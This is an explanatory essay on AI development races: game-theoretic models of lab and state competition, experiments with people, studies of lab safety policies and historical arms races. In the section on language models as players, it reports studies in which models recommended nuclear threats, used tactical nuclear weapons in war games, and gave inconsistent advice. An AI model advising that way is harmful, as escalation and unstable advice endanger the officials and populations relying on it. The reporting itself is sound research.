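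Labs have used new models internally for weeks or months before releasing them. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before its release. More recent models have probably had shorter periods of internal use, but labs could start to hold back models that speed up AI research, to avoid helping competitors. Of the 20 interviewees in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) who gave a clear answer about models capable of AI research, half expected labs to keep such models internal, and only 20% expected a public release. Some pointed to forces against keeping models internal, including commercial pressure, leaks and the industry's habit of boasting.

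Regulation doesn't close the gap. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that many compliance rules assume separate product releases, whereas labs keep changing the systems they use internally. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside risk evaluators, such as METR, inside labs. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), Larsen and Dean propose that labs publish audited figures on how they use their compute.

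The least realistic assumption in this calculation is that unreleased models do nothing. A model that does AI research can help its owner long before release, which makes cheating more attractive than the formula implies. It can also cause a catastrophe before release. That risk makes cheating less attractive to a firm that understands it, but everyone else is exposed to a danger they can't see.

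### Does information help or hurt?

Armstrong and colleagues found that teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability. The lag result seems to contradict this, but each result follows from its own assumptions. The two concern different kinds of information, which rivals can use in different ways.

In the older model, teams learn who is strong and who is weak before making their only choice, so they can use that knowledge only to decide how much safety to give up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms learn whether a rival is keeping to the safe speed while they can still react. A firm that expects its rival to notice and respond has less to gain from speeding up.

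The models also differ in how much a small advantage is worth. In the older model, when capabilities are public, a tiny advantage wins everything, so the danger is greatest when two teams are evenly matched. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a tiny advantage brings slightly higher profits, and evenly matched firms find it easiest to slow down together. The model of Emery-Xu and colleagues lies between the two because luck can outweigh a small advantage, which makes public information less dangerous than in the older model.

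So it makes sense to be more open about conduct than about relative strength, especially when small leads are decisive, though the two are hard to separate in practice. Reporting that a lab has stayed within an agreed limit reveals much less about how close its rivals are than publishing the scores of its unreleased models. Audited compute figures are closer to a report on conduct, but they would also reveal which labs have the most compute.

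Information about rivals' conduct can also backfire if they distrust each other. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops can never start again, and its rival learns of the stop only after a random delay. Each firm also suspects that its rival may never be willing to stop. In one example, each firm puts the chance that its rival is willing at only about 8%. If the average delay is more than 2.3 time units, there is an equilibrium in which willing firms stop at once. If it is between about 0.6 and 2.3, every equilibrium is a race that continues until catastrophe, because each firm would rather keep going until it has proof that the other has stopped. Only if the average delay is below about 0.6 does a firm do better by stopping first and counting on a willing rival to follow.

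A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore be worse than none when stopping is irreversible and trust is low. But in the September model, where firms can resume at any time and neither doubts that the other is rational, a shorter lag never makes pacing harder.

### The suicide region

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, comes to a much bleaker conclusion, which is that rivals will deploy a dangerous AI early however large the shared catastrophe would be. Tan's players are two states competing to deploy AGI. Let V be its value, I the cost of deploying it, π the probability that it is safe, D the damage that each state suffers if it isn't, and S the share of the value that goes to the loser. The first state to deploy gets

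(1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I,

and the other gets

SπV − (1 − π)D.

The expected damage, (1 − π)D, is the same in both expressions, so it cancels when a state compares going first with going second. Going first is therefore better whenever V is above I/((1 − 2S)π), whatever the size of D. But deploying has a positive expected payoff only if V is above (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π), which rises with D. Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the suicide region, where states deploy even though they expect to lose by it.

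If I is 1, π is 0.5, D is 10 and the winner takes everything (S = 0), the suicide region runs from V = 2 to V = 12. At V = 6, the state that deploys first expects −3 and the other expects −5, so each would rather be first. If D is 100 instead, the payoffs are −48 and −50, and going first is still better by 2. A state that holds back from AGI is still exposed to a rival's accident, which Tan contrasts with a nuclear standoff, where a state that holds its fire can expect to survive.

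Tan's result concerns the size of the catastrophe, not its probability. A failed deployment wins no prize, so the threshold for racing rises from 2 to 10 as π falls from 0.5 to 0.1. A higher hazard also discourages racing in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

The result changes if one state thinks its own AI would be safer than its rival's. The damage then no longer cancels out, and the worse the potential catastrophe, the sooner that state deploys. With the numbers above, if a state puts its own chance of success at 50% and its rival's at 30%, then even if AGI had no value, it would rather deploy than let the rival do so. Tan sees this reasoning in the public statements of several lab leaders, who justify their own haste by citing the carelessness of others.

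The weak point is the meaning of "going second". In Tan's comparison, a state that waits always sees its rival deploy, with no more safety research done than if it had deployed itself. Both states waiting is not an option. Suppose it were, that it had a value of 0, and that if both tried to deploy, each would be equally likely to get there first. With V = 6 and D = 10, the payoffs would be:

| | B waits | B deploys |
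|---|---|---|
| A waits | 0, 0 | −5, −3 |
| A deploys | −3, −5 | −4, −4 |

This is the trust dilemma. Each side does best to deploy if its rival deploys, as Tan holds, but to wait if its rival waits. By the earlier formula for this game, A should wait if it thinks B is more than 25% likely to wait. If D is 100, this threshold drops to about 2%. Once joint waiting is possible, a larger catastrophe makes restraint easier, the opposite of Tan's conclusion.

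Tan defends the narrower comparison by arguing that the race is already under way, so a rival will accelerate by default and a state can't deter it. That is an empirical claim, which doesn't follow from the algebra. For the bleak result to hold with D at 100, a state would have to be 98% sure that its rival will deploy regardless.

### Which assumptions fit AI better

The two models disagree mainly about whether rivals respond to restraint and whether the winner takes everything.

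The statements by Hassabis and Amodei fit Fudenberg and Koh's middle region, in which each firm would slow down if the others did. But these statements commit them to nothing, and so far are weak evidence of what labs would do. Frontier development also takes years of visible spending on chips and data centres, which gives rivals many chances to respond to each other. Tan's single irreversible decision better describes the last stage of a race, if there is one.

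Labs' leads have been short and their discoveries have leaked quickly, so the prize has been closer to gradually rising profits than to winner-takes-all. That could change if AI systems begin to improve themselves so fast that a small lead becomes a decisive strategic advantage, a superiority large enough for one actor to impose its will on all others. In Tan's formula, the threshold for racing doubles if the loser gets a quarter of the value instead of nothing, and the suicide region disappears if the loser gets half. Fudenberg and Koh's model is therefore the better guide to commercial competition between labs today, while Tan's fits a contest between governments that expect the loser to lose everything, whether or not they are right.

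Tan also thinks that monitoring would calm the early stages of such a contest but could set off a sprint at the end, when the trailing state sees that its rival is about to succeed. This matches the older finding about information, because in both cases the prize is decisive and there is no time left to respond.

The models differ on what would follow a warning shot, a serious but survivable AI accident. Tan expects little to change unless governments respond by changing the payoffs, for example by sharing the prize. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, an accident that convinced firms the hazard was 0.7 rather than 0.4 would move them from conditions where only racing can be sustained to conditions where they could slow down together. How labs and governments behave after the next serious accident would be a better test than anything their leaders have said.

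Both models treat the players as equals, which describes the leading labs better than the United States and China. Roussel and colleagues let two states differ in capability and find one further outcome, in which the leading state pauses for fear of a catastrophe while the other keeps racing. Slowing down may also set a player back less than Fudenberg and Koh assume. In their model, a firm that slows down never recovers the lost ground unless its rival slows down too. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that the United States could slow down because it has about nine times as much AI compute as China, an advantage that slower research would not remove.

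A harder problem is that Fudenberg and Koh's model assumes everyone knows how fast safety advances, which nobody knows for real alignment research. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) finds that a regulator can guarantee limits on both monthly risk and delay only if it knows a minimum rate at which safety research will produce results. Labs that want to pace have a similar problem, since they can't match their speed to an unknown threshold. The rate of safety progress also isn't fixed in reality, because a lab could raise it by moving compute from capabilities to safety. In the model, faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain.

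Firms and governments also act on their own estimate of the hazard. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss loss of control as science fiction because policymakers have no concrete evidence or experience of it. In the example with cutoffs of 0.5 and 1, two players that put the hazard at 0.4 will race even if it is actually 0.9. Faster monitoring of each other won't help them until they have better evidence about the danger.

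## How people, governments and AI models behave in races

In the formal models, rivalry makes players less careful, but rivals can sometimes hold back together if each can see what the other is doing. The players in these models understand their payoffs and act on them, whereas people make mistakes and copy each other, and governments often have to guess how far along a rival is. The evidence on actual behavior comes from experiments with paid volunteers, role-playing games, tests of language models and a few historical races.

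### A laboratory race

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026, researchers recruited 471 people online, paired them up, and told each to act as a company in a technology race. The main analysis covers 338 of them.

In every round, both players chose at the same time between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half. Unsafe development also earned more points immediately, 2.4 against a safe rival and 2 against an unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for safe development. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

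But a winner could lose everything. A winner who had played unsafe in every round faced the maximum risk, which was 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the pair. One who had played unsafe in half the rounds faced half that risk. A player who finished behind faced no risk.

With a maximum risk of 90%, two players who always chose safe would earn 59 points each on average, and two who always chose unsafe would earn about 7. Players still chose unsafe 56% of the time, the same rate as when the maximum was 60%. When the maximum was 10%, they chose unsafe 64% of the time.

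The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that a person's taste for risk, measured in a separate gambling task, would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The first failure is less surprising because both settings fall in the range where all-safe and all-unsafe play are each stable, so what a player should do depends heavily on what the rival does.

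Players responded to their rivals' moves. The odds that a player would choose the unsafe option were about 2.4 times as high after a rival's unsafe move as after a safe one. If a player had a 50% chance of choosing unsafe after a safe move, the chance after an unsafe move would be about 70%.

The finding in the title is shakier. When both players had chosen safe in the previous round, the odds of an unsafe choice rose by about a third for each step a player was behind. This result is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it loses significance without a control for players' first moves. Among players who had just chosen unsafe themselves, the estimates suggest instead that those ahead were slightly more likely to do so again. The researchers found all of these patterns in exploratory analyses after their planned tests had failed, so the patterns need replication.

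The researchers also simulated a population in which everyone follows one of four strategies. One is always safe, one is always unsafe, and two copy the rival's last move, with one starting safe and the other unsafe. When higher-earning strategies spread quickly, always unsafe dominates at a maximum risk of 10%, the copying strategy that starts unsafe dominates at 60%, and the one that starts safe dominates at 90%. However, the version that best fitted the players was very noisy, with earnings only weakly influencing which strategies spread. The fit is therefore weak evidence of which strategies individual players used.

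The copying matters most for the formal models. Fudenberg and Koh's account of joint slowdowns requires players who react to each other's conduct, as these players did. But one player's shortcut can also lead another to take one.

The experiment is weaker evidence about labs and states. Every player had a rival, so it can't separate the effect of competition on unsafe play from that of the higher immediate pay. The setback also hit only the winner, whereas the catastrophe in the formal models hits everyone. The players were individuals, 28 years old on average, playing nine or ten rounds for a few pounds. A lab has safety staff, investors and a reputation to protect. Its leaders may understand the danger much better than these players did, or have much stronger reasons to ignore it.

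### Role-playing the race to advanced AI

Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game, has better-informed players but far less experimental control. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) draw on 43 games they ran between September 2020 and July 2024.

Four teams play the US and Chinese governments and two technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. In each turn, which represents about two years, a team can take two policy actions it devises and chooses which AI research to fund. It can keep any of this secret. All teams commit to their choices before learning what the others chose, and a facilitator then decides what happens. Research unlocks more advanced technologies, up to AI that would change society as profoundly as farming or the steam engine did. When a team deploys such a system, a dice roll usually decides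 whether it is safe.

Some patterns recurred across the games. Companies lectured governments on the importance of safety and then neglected it themselves. Governments dealt with the problems caused by the last generation of AI while companies were building the next one. Theft of AI secrets was among the most common events. In around a third of the more recent games, China moved against Taiwan, mainly for its chip factories. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI in the same final turn. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from getting there. Agreements to slow down or develop the technology jointly were rare, and at least one party usually broke them.

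In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI the option to wait because of safety concerns, but no team took it. Some players paused earlier, before anyone had reached that level, and their games tended to end better.

This resembles the final sprint that Tan expects when the prize is decisive. But the game encourages a sprint because it ends, and a team that waits on the last turn may give up its only chance to win, while a real lab that waits a month still exists afterwards.

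Another problem is that the players chose to take part. Groups mostly heard about the game by word of mouth. At least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Five took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI risk. Such players might be more careful than real executives, which would make their refusal to wait more alarming. But they had also signed up for a game about an AI race, and may have acted ruthlessly because they thought the scenario called for it. The games don't show which explanation is right.

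Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge a further weakness. The three facilitators had helped design the game, decided how players' actions turned out, and later listed the patterns from memory. Completed report forms exist for only 17 of the games, and the paper gives no counts for most of the patterns. Many of the players were American or European, so the finding that "China" took safety at least as seriously as the United States mainly reflects how Westerners imagine the Chinese government. The games are useful for finding scenarios that planners have overlooked, such as an attack by the losing side, but not for estimating how likely those scenarios are.

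### Language models as players and advisers

Governments may soon take advice on such decisions from AI. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. But language models can still influence the assessments and options those humans receive, as *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) points out.

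In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same race game as the human volunteers. Models with similar overall rates of unsafe play reacted quite differently to risk, to a rival's moves and to being ahead or behind. A model could recall the rules well but track the state of the race poorly and misjudge expected payoffs. Presenting the same game in a different form sometimes changed a model's later choices. An unsafe move by a language model may therefore be a mistake about the game rather than a strategy.

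Cobben and colleagues tested 15 models on 1,535 high-stakes scenarios, each built around one of six standard games. In the main results, each model played against a copy of itself without communicating. The two copies reached the outcome with the highest total payoff in 61% of cases. The rates for the three games most relevant to an AI race were:

| Game | Average of all models | Highest | Lowest |
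|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 47% | 98% (Claude 4.5 Opus) | 2% (Grok 4.1 Fast) |
| Trust dilemma | 57% | 85% (Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3 8B) | 20% (Grok 4.1 Fast) |
| Chicken | 77% | 92% (Claude 4.5 Opus) | 36% (Qwen3 8B) |

In a prisoner's dilemma, then, one government's AI adviser might nearly always recommend restraint and another's almost never. Presentation also affects the models' choices. In the prisoner's dilemma and chicken, adding numerical payoffs to the story lowered the rate of best joint outcomes by about 11 percentage points. When Cobben and colleagues removed the story and left only the payoffs, models made the self-interested choice in about 91% of prisoner's dilemmas. An official who summarises a crisis as a payoff table might therefore get more aggressive advice than one who describes it in words.

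Some remedies helped. Telling six of the models that a trusted mediator was recommending actions to both sides raised the rate of best joint outcomes by 31 percentage points. But promises backfired in the game of chicken, where models that expected the other side to give way often pressed on. Mutual crashes rose from 6% to 26% when the players could exchange messages, and to 38% when they could sign contracts. The models made one-off choices in scenarios that another AI model wrote, so the results are weak evidence about how a model would behave over months of negotiation.

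Jensen and colleagues gave eight models 151 scenarios written by specialists in international relations. They varied the country and the wording and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model. Nearly all of these were threats, and each model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers. The average for threats and use combined was 31% when the model was advising North Korea and 10% when it was advising the United States, a difference that may partly reflect the countries' real doctrines.

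The models were also inconsistent, giving the same answer in all five runs to only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24% of these questions, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asked more than once could therefore get support for whichever option they already preferred.

On arms control, GLM and Gemini declined to cooperate in about 70% of answers. The format may partly explain this, since it offered only cooperation or refusal. In a small follow-up that let models reject both options and propose something else, they did so in 14 of 24 arms-control answers, and all 14 proposed conditional cooperation. Jensen and colleagues collected no human answers for comparison, so we don't know whether experts would have been calmer or more consistent.

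Longer crises produced far more violence. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three models played 21 games as leaders of rival nuclear powers, each turn choosing from actions that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each model used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% to 86% of its games. The length of the games explains part of the contrast with the benchmark. They lasted about 16 turns on average, and a model with a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons in each turn would use them in about 28% of games that long. The rest of the contrast must come from the models or from the game, which produced a winner every time and gave one side a risk-tolerant leader.

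No model chose even a minor concession. Deadlines also seemed to matter a lot. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways, so Payne can't fully isolate the effect of time. If deadlines do encourage escalation, that matters for AI races, because a government that expects its rival to win permanently within months also faces a deadline.

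Developers have since replaced the models in these studies, so the exact rates are out of date. Results differed widely between models, wordings and runs, which is a reason to test any system that advises a government in the form officials will use.

### The Manhattan Project without a German bomb

The Manhattan Project, the US-led programme that built the first atomic bombs, grew out of fear of losing a race to Germany. German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and in August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that fission might lead to extremely powerful bombs.

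Germany dropped out of the race for the atomic bomb early. In June 1942, after meeting the physicist Werner Heisenberg, the armaments minister Albert Speer concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war. German scientists carried on with small-scale work, mostly towards a reactor. The United States was just starting its crash programme and didn't know that Germany had dropped out.

By early 1944 British intelligence had concluded that Germany was doing no large-scale work on a bomb. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted firmer proof. In November 1944 the Alsos mission, a team sent to Europe to investigate German science, found a German physicist's papers in Strasbourg. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific head, concluded from them that Germany had no bomb and was not close to getting one. The mission kept looking for confirmation until April 1945,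 when it found the unfinished German reactor in a cave at Haigerloch.

This news did not slow the project. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, left at the end of 1944 because the German threat had gone, but almost all his colleagues stayed. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, testified in 1954 that they had never worked harder to speed things up than after Germany surrendered in May 1945. He also recalled intense pressure to test the bomb before the Allied leaders met at Potsdam. The test took place on 16 July, the day before the conference opened.

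By then the project had other purposes. In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed that they might use the bomb against Japan, which was still fighting. Groves testified in 1954 that he had regarded the Soviet Union as the real enemy almost from the start. The government had also spent nearly two billion dollars, and officials would have had to explain a project that produced nothing.

Overestimating Germany's bomb program helped to launch the Manhattan Project, and correcting the mistake hardly changed the project's pace. Better intelligence may likewise fail to calm an AI race if it arrives after a project has acquired a budget, a workforce and new reasons to continue. But the case does not show that momentum alone kept the Manhattan Project going, because the United States was also at war with Japan, and nobody can know what would have happened if Germany had been the only enemy.

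The comparison with AI fails in other ways. Chinese labs regularly release capable models, so an investigation like the Alsos mission would not find that the United States has no rival. It might find that the Chinese government is not trying to build superintelligence. The Manhattan Project also had nothing to sell before the bomb worked, whereas AI labs earn money while developing their systems and would have commercial reasons to continue even if the foreign rival disappeared. AI developers also have to worry that their systems might pursue goals of their own, which the bomb's builders did not.

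### The missile gap

In the missile gap, the United States had a real rival but greatly overestimated its strength. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik that October. US intelligence then estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 such missiles ready within a few years. Analysts based that number on what they judged Soviet industry could produce, without having seen the missiles.

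Khrushchev was bluffing. He had almost no long-range missiles, because the Soviet rocket was too cumbersome to deploy in large numbers. President Eisenhower doubted that there was a gap, partly because American U-2 spy planes had found no sign of mass deployment. But he couldn't prove it, because the planes had photographed only part of the country, and he couldn't explain his doubts to the public because he didn't want to reveal the flights. The armed services drew different conclusions from the same evidence. In 1960 the Air Force, which would operate most of America's long-range missiles, expected about 200 Soviet missiles by the middle of 1961, while the Army and the Navy expected about 50.

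John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960. In February 1961 his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that it didn't exist, and the White House disowned the remark. Photographs from the new Corona satellites confirmed that McNamara was right. In September 1961 an intelligence estimate put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers, and even that was too high. The next month McNamara's deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, told the public that the United States was well ahead.

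The American build-up continued anyway. Kennedy had accelerated the Minuteman and Polaris missile programmes early in 1961, and the United States later deployed 1,000 Minutemen and 656 missiles on Polaris submarines. McNamara acknowledged in 1967 that the country would not have needed such a large arsenal with better information about Soviet plans. As with the German bomb, accurate information came after leaders had made commitments that were hard to reverse. The true numbers could have reduced the rush only if they had come out before 1961.

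The bluff harmed the Soviet Union too. In October 1960 its engineers were rushing to test a better missile, the R-16. They made repairs while the rocket stood fully fuelled on the launch pad, and it exploded, killing dozens of people, including Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the commander of the missile forces. Here the side that really was behind cut corners on safety, although its leaders also wanted a success in time for the anniversary of the Russian Revolution. In 1962 Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba, partly to make up for the weakness that Gilpatric had exposed.

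Satellites settled the question about missiles, but they would be less help with AI. They can find a data centre but can't show what the models inside it can do. Outsiders can test the models a rival releases, which is better evidence than Eisenhower had, but this tells them little about models a lab keeps to itself. Misjudging a rival may also have different consequences. Extra missiles wasted money and made the standoff more dangerous, but they did not become harder for their owners to control as they improved, as AI systems might. A lab that wrongly believes it is behind might deploy a system before finding out whether it is aligned.

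Governments can also underestimate their rivals, so these two false alarms do not show that fears about rivals are usually exaggerated. In 1949 the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most likely have its first atomic bomb in mid-1953. The Soviet Union, helped by spies inside the Manhattan Project, tested one in August 1949.

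## How competition between labs sets their pace

Governments misjudged their rivals in the missile gap and the race for the atomic bomb. But AI labs can test a competitor's new model on the day it is released, so mistaken beliefs about rivals can't fully explain why they race. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) splits the pressure on a lab into parts and calculates how much more slowly labs would go if the same rule applied to all of them.

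### Compute, danger and a prize

In Gan's model, three labs each develop AI on their own compute, which doubles every six months. Each lab divides its compute among serving customers, capability research (training stronger models) and safety research. At full speed, a lab spends half its compute on capability research, 5% on safety research and the rest on customers. The safety share is fixed, so a lab slows down by moving compute from capability research to customers.

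The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Stronger AI speeds up research, so progress accelerates. At full speed the takeoff lasts 18 months, and half of the progress comes in the last three.

Running a model of a given capability is dangerous for as long as it goes on. Training a stronger one adds further danger, because nobody yet knows how it will behave. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces both. The hazard at any moment is

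(h + k × speed) × e^(−S),

where h is the danger of running current models, k is the danger per unit of new capability, speed is how fast capability is rising, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. A year of safety research at the 5% share adds about 1.03 to S, which cuts the hazard at every later stage to 36% of what it would have been.

Slower research therefore lets a lab reach each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but it also exposes the lab to the danger at that level for more months. Gan defines the value of a month as the net reduction in total hazard from one more month of delay. At full speed this is 8.3%, enough to lower the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 73%. If the labs learned nothing from safety research, the value of a month would be negative, and nobody in the model would have a reason to slow down.

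In a race between three labs, a catastrophe at any one of them destroys the future value of all three. If there is no catastrophe, the labs compete for a commercial prize worth half of the industry's total value. Each month of lead raises a lab's odds of beating a given rival by about 8%. A lab that is a year ahead of both rivals wins the prize 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three are level.

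### Why a lab won't wait

Delay is worthwhile for a lab only if the value of a month's delay exceeds some threshold. If the three labs decided together, the only downside of delay would be later profits. Gan discounts profits at 3% a year, so the threshold would be 0.25% a month. The prize wouldn't matter, because one of the labs would win it whatever shared speed they chose.

A lab that decides alone has a higher hurdle. Its speed endangers the future profits of three labs, but it counts only its own loss, which is a third of the total. This is the hazard externality, and it triples the hurdle to 0.75%. Waiting also worsens the lab's odds in the contest, which costs it about 2.5% of its expected payoff per month. Since the lab counts only a third of the hazard that its delay would remove, this cost triples too, to 7.5%. In general the hurdle is

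Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where N is the number of labs, r the discount rate, κ the sensitivity of the contest to a head start, and π the prize's share of the industry's value. With N = 3, r = 0.25%, κ = 7.5% and π = 0.5, it comes to about 8.3%, or 33 times the hurdle for labs that decide together.

The table gives the results with both forces, with each one alone, and under a common rule that sets every lab's research share for their joint benefit. (The figure of 37 months follows from Gan's formula for arrival dates.)

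| | Compute for capability research | Takeoff period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest, but no hazard externality | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Hazard externality, but no contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

How much of the danger comes from the contest depends on whether the contest or the hazard externality is removed first. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. Removing it after the externality closes only 39% of the gap. The average is 65%. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A lab that ignores two thirds of the danger it causes will accept far more of it for the same chance at the prize.

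If the full-speed risk is 25% instead of 75%, the common rule lowers the risk to 3.8%, and the contest's average share of the gap falls to 44%. The hazard externality then accounts for more of the gap than the contest does.

### How much rests on the inputs

These numbers describe a scenario and are not a forecast. Gan took the 18 months, the 75% risk, the number of labs and the effect of a strict safety regime from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed most of the rest.

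Gan also chose the contest's sensitivity rather than estimating it, picking the value that makes racing labs put half their compute into research. The fitted model therefore attributes anything else that hurries the labs to the contest. If executives think the danger is well below 75%, or want to beat China for patriotic reasons, the model counts this as eagerness for the prize.

The calibration fails if the takeoff would last less than about 13 months at full speed, because the same total danger is then concentrated in fewer months and hurrying through them becomes relatively safer. In a nine-month takeoff, a lab whose rivals put half their compute into research would do better either by almost stopping or by going as fast as it can, so no contest sensitivity makes putting in half a stable choice. The median forecasts that Gan cites for this stretch of progress range from 9 to 18 months,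 so a takeoff this short is a real possibility. With the original sensitivity, labs in a takeoff of 9 or 12 months put 95% of their compute into research, the most the model allows.

Gan's conclusion that the contest is the main cause of racing also fails if the full-speed risk is below about 12%, because discounting and the hazard externality alone would then push labs past the 50% share, even without a prize. Surveys of AI researchers report median risks of 5% to 10%. Those figures don't assume a full-speed takeoff, which would presumably be riskier, but someone who believes them has little reason to accept Gan's conclusion.

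The 69 months depend on another strong assumption, that compute keeps doubling for almost six years while labs do hardly any research. By the end, compute has grown about 2,900-fold, so 0.06% of it is more than all the compute the labs started with. Investors might not keep buying chips at that rate for labs whose models had almost stopped improving. The finding that racing is more dangerous than the common rule is more robust than the size of the effect, since it holds in every case Gan tabulates.

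### One careful lab, or fewer labs

If one lab adopts the 0.06% share on its own, its two rivals slow down only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. This reduction is 27% of what the same limit would achieve if it applied to all three labs. Most of it comes from the careful lab's own AI becoming less dangerous, since the risk would fall to about 61% even if the rivals didn't react.

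In Gan's baseline, a slight slowdown by one lab leaves the others' pace unchanged. The others would slow down a little if the prize were larger relative to the rest of the labs' value, and speed up if it were smaller. According to UChicago Harris (2026), however, a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues implies that rivals should slow down when one firm credibly commits to more caution, and that all of them can end up better off. So whether one lab can get others to slow down by slowing down itself depends partly on how large the prize is, which nobody has measured.

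Adding labs makes each one race harder in Gan's model, because each lab takes account of a smaller share of the danger and has more rivals to take the prize from. With two labs, each puts 11% of its compute into research. With three, each puts in 50%, and with four, each reaches the 95% limit. The risk rises from 53% to 75% and then to 81%. In this version, the industry's total hazard at a given speed stays the same however many labs there are. If each additional lab brings its own hazard instead, labs may do less research as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates, up to five labs.

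Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide a fixed pool of resources among the firms instead of giving each new firm its own, and they also find that more firms make the race faster and less safe. Above a critical number of firms, all of them race even though each expects achieving AGI to leave it worse off. A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win, much as in Tan's suicide region.

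This critical number of firms also determines whether limits on compute help. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. They also make AGI more dangerous when the number of firms is above the critical number, but safer when it is below, because firms can do more safety work. A cap on compute could therefore make AGI more dangerous in an industry with only a few labs. UChicago Harris quotes Dziuda recommending limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

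Competition can also slow firms down. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find that a firm may delay its entry to learn from its rivals' experiments at no cost. A race to the bottom becomes more likely when the firms' technologies are similar. The leading labs build similar kinds of models and quickly copy each other's discoveries, which suggests that their situation is closer to a race to the bottom than to the case where firms delay.

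### What open publication would change

Gan concludes that labs would slow to the pace of the common rule, even without the rule, if each published its capability findings immediately. Every lab would then work from the same frontier, so faster research would advance all of them together and improve no lab's odds of winning the prize. Each lab's research would also move the whole industry closer to danger and to profit in the same proportion, so each lab would face the same trade-off as the industry.

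Armstrong and colleagues found that public information about how capable each team is could make a race more dangerous. A published benchmark score is information of this kind, because a lab can use it to see how far it has to go to overtake a rival. The finding does not cover published methods, which labs can use to close the gap.

Real publication would achieve much less than this. If labs published their findings after six months, a lab could still gain a six-month head start, which at Gan's fitted sensitivity raises its odds against a rival by more than half. Labs could also keep their best results private. Foreign rivals, which Gan leaves out, could use whatever was published. The model counts only catastrophes from misalignment, not the harm that criminals or terrorists could do with published methods. Like a speed limit, open publication would need enforcement, and Gan's model doesn't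 show that openly releasing a few AI models brings part of the benefit.

### What labs have promised

Since 2023, labs have published voluntary safety policies, and in 2026 some of their leaders and employees began to ask for slower progress. Neither the policies nor the requests have yet set a common limit on how fast labs develop AI.

| Measure | What it promises or asks for | Does it limit speed? | Does it bind rivals? |
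|---|---|---|---|
| Competitor clauses in safety policies | Safeguards for dangerous models, which a lab may relax if a rival's are weaker | Only if safeguards aren't ready in time | No |
| Anthropic's policy since February 2026 | Delay if Anthropic is clearly ahead, or if all its close rivals are safe and it isn't | In those two cases | No |
| *Pacing the Frontier* letter, July 2026 | US support for tools to pace automated AI research | Not by itself | No |
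| Amodei's call, September 2026 | Slower growth of capabilities | Only if labs or governments act on it | No |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Controls, audits and board oversight | No | Six companies signed, without penalties |
| Amodei's proposal, November 2026 | A law with testing and mandatory waits | Yes | US labs, if Congress passes it |

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety policies. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six of these policies, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, assessed a model's danger partly by comparison with rivals' models. Anthropic's first policy allowed looser restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". From October 2024, its policy allowed them if a rival was about to cross a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards.

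In April 2025, OpenAI added its own clause, under which it "may adjust" its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause.

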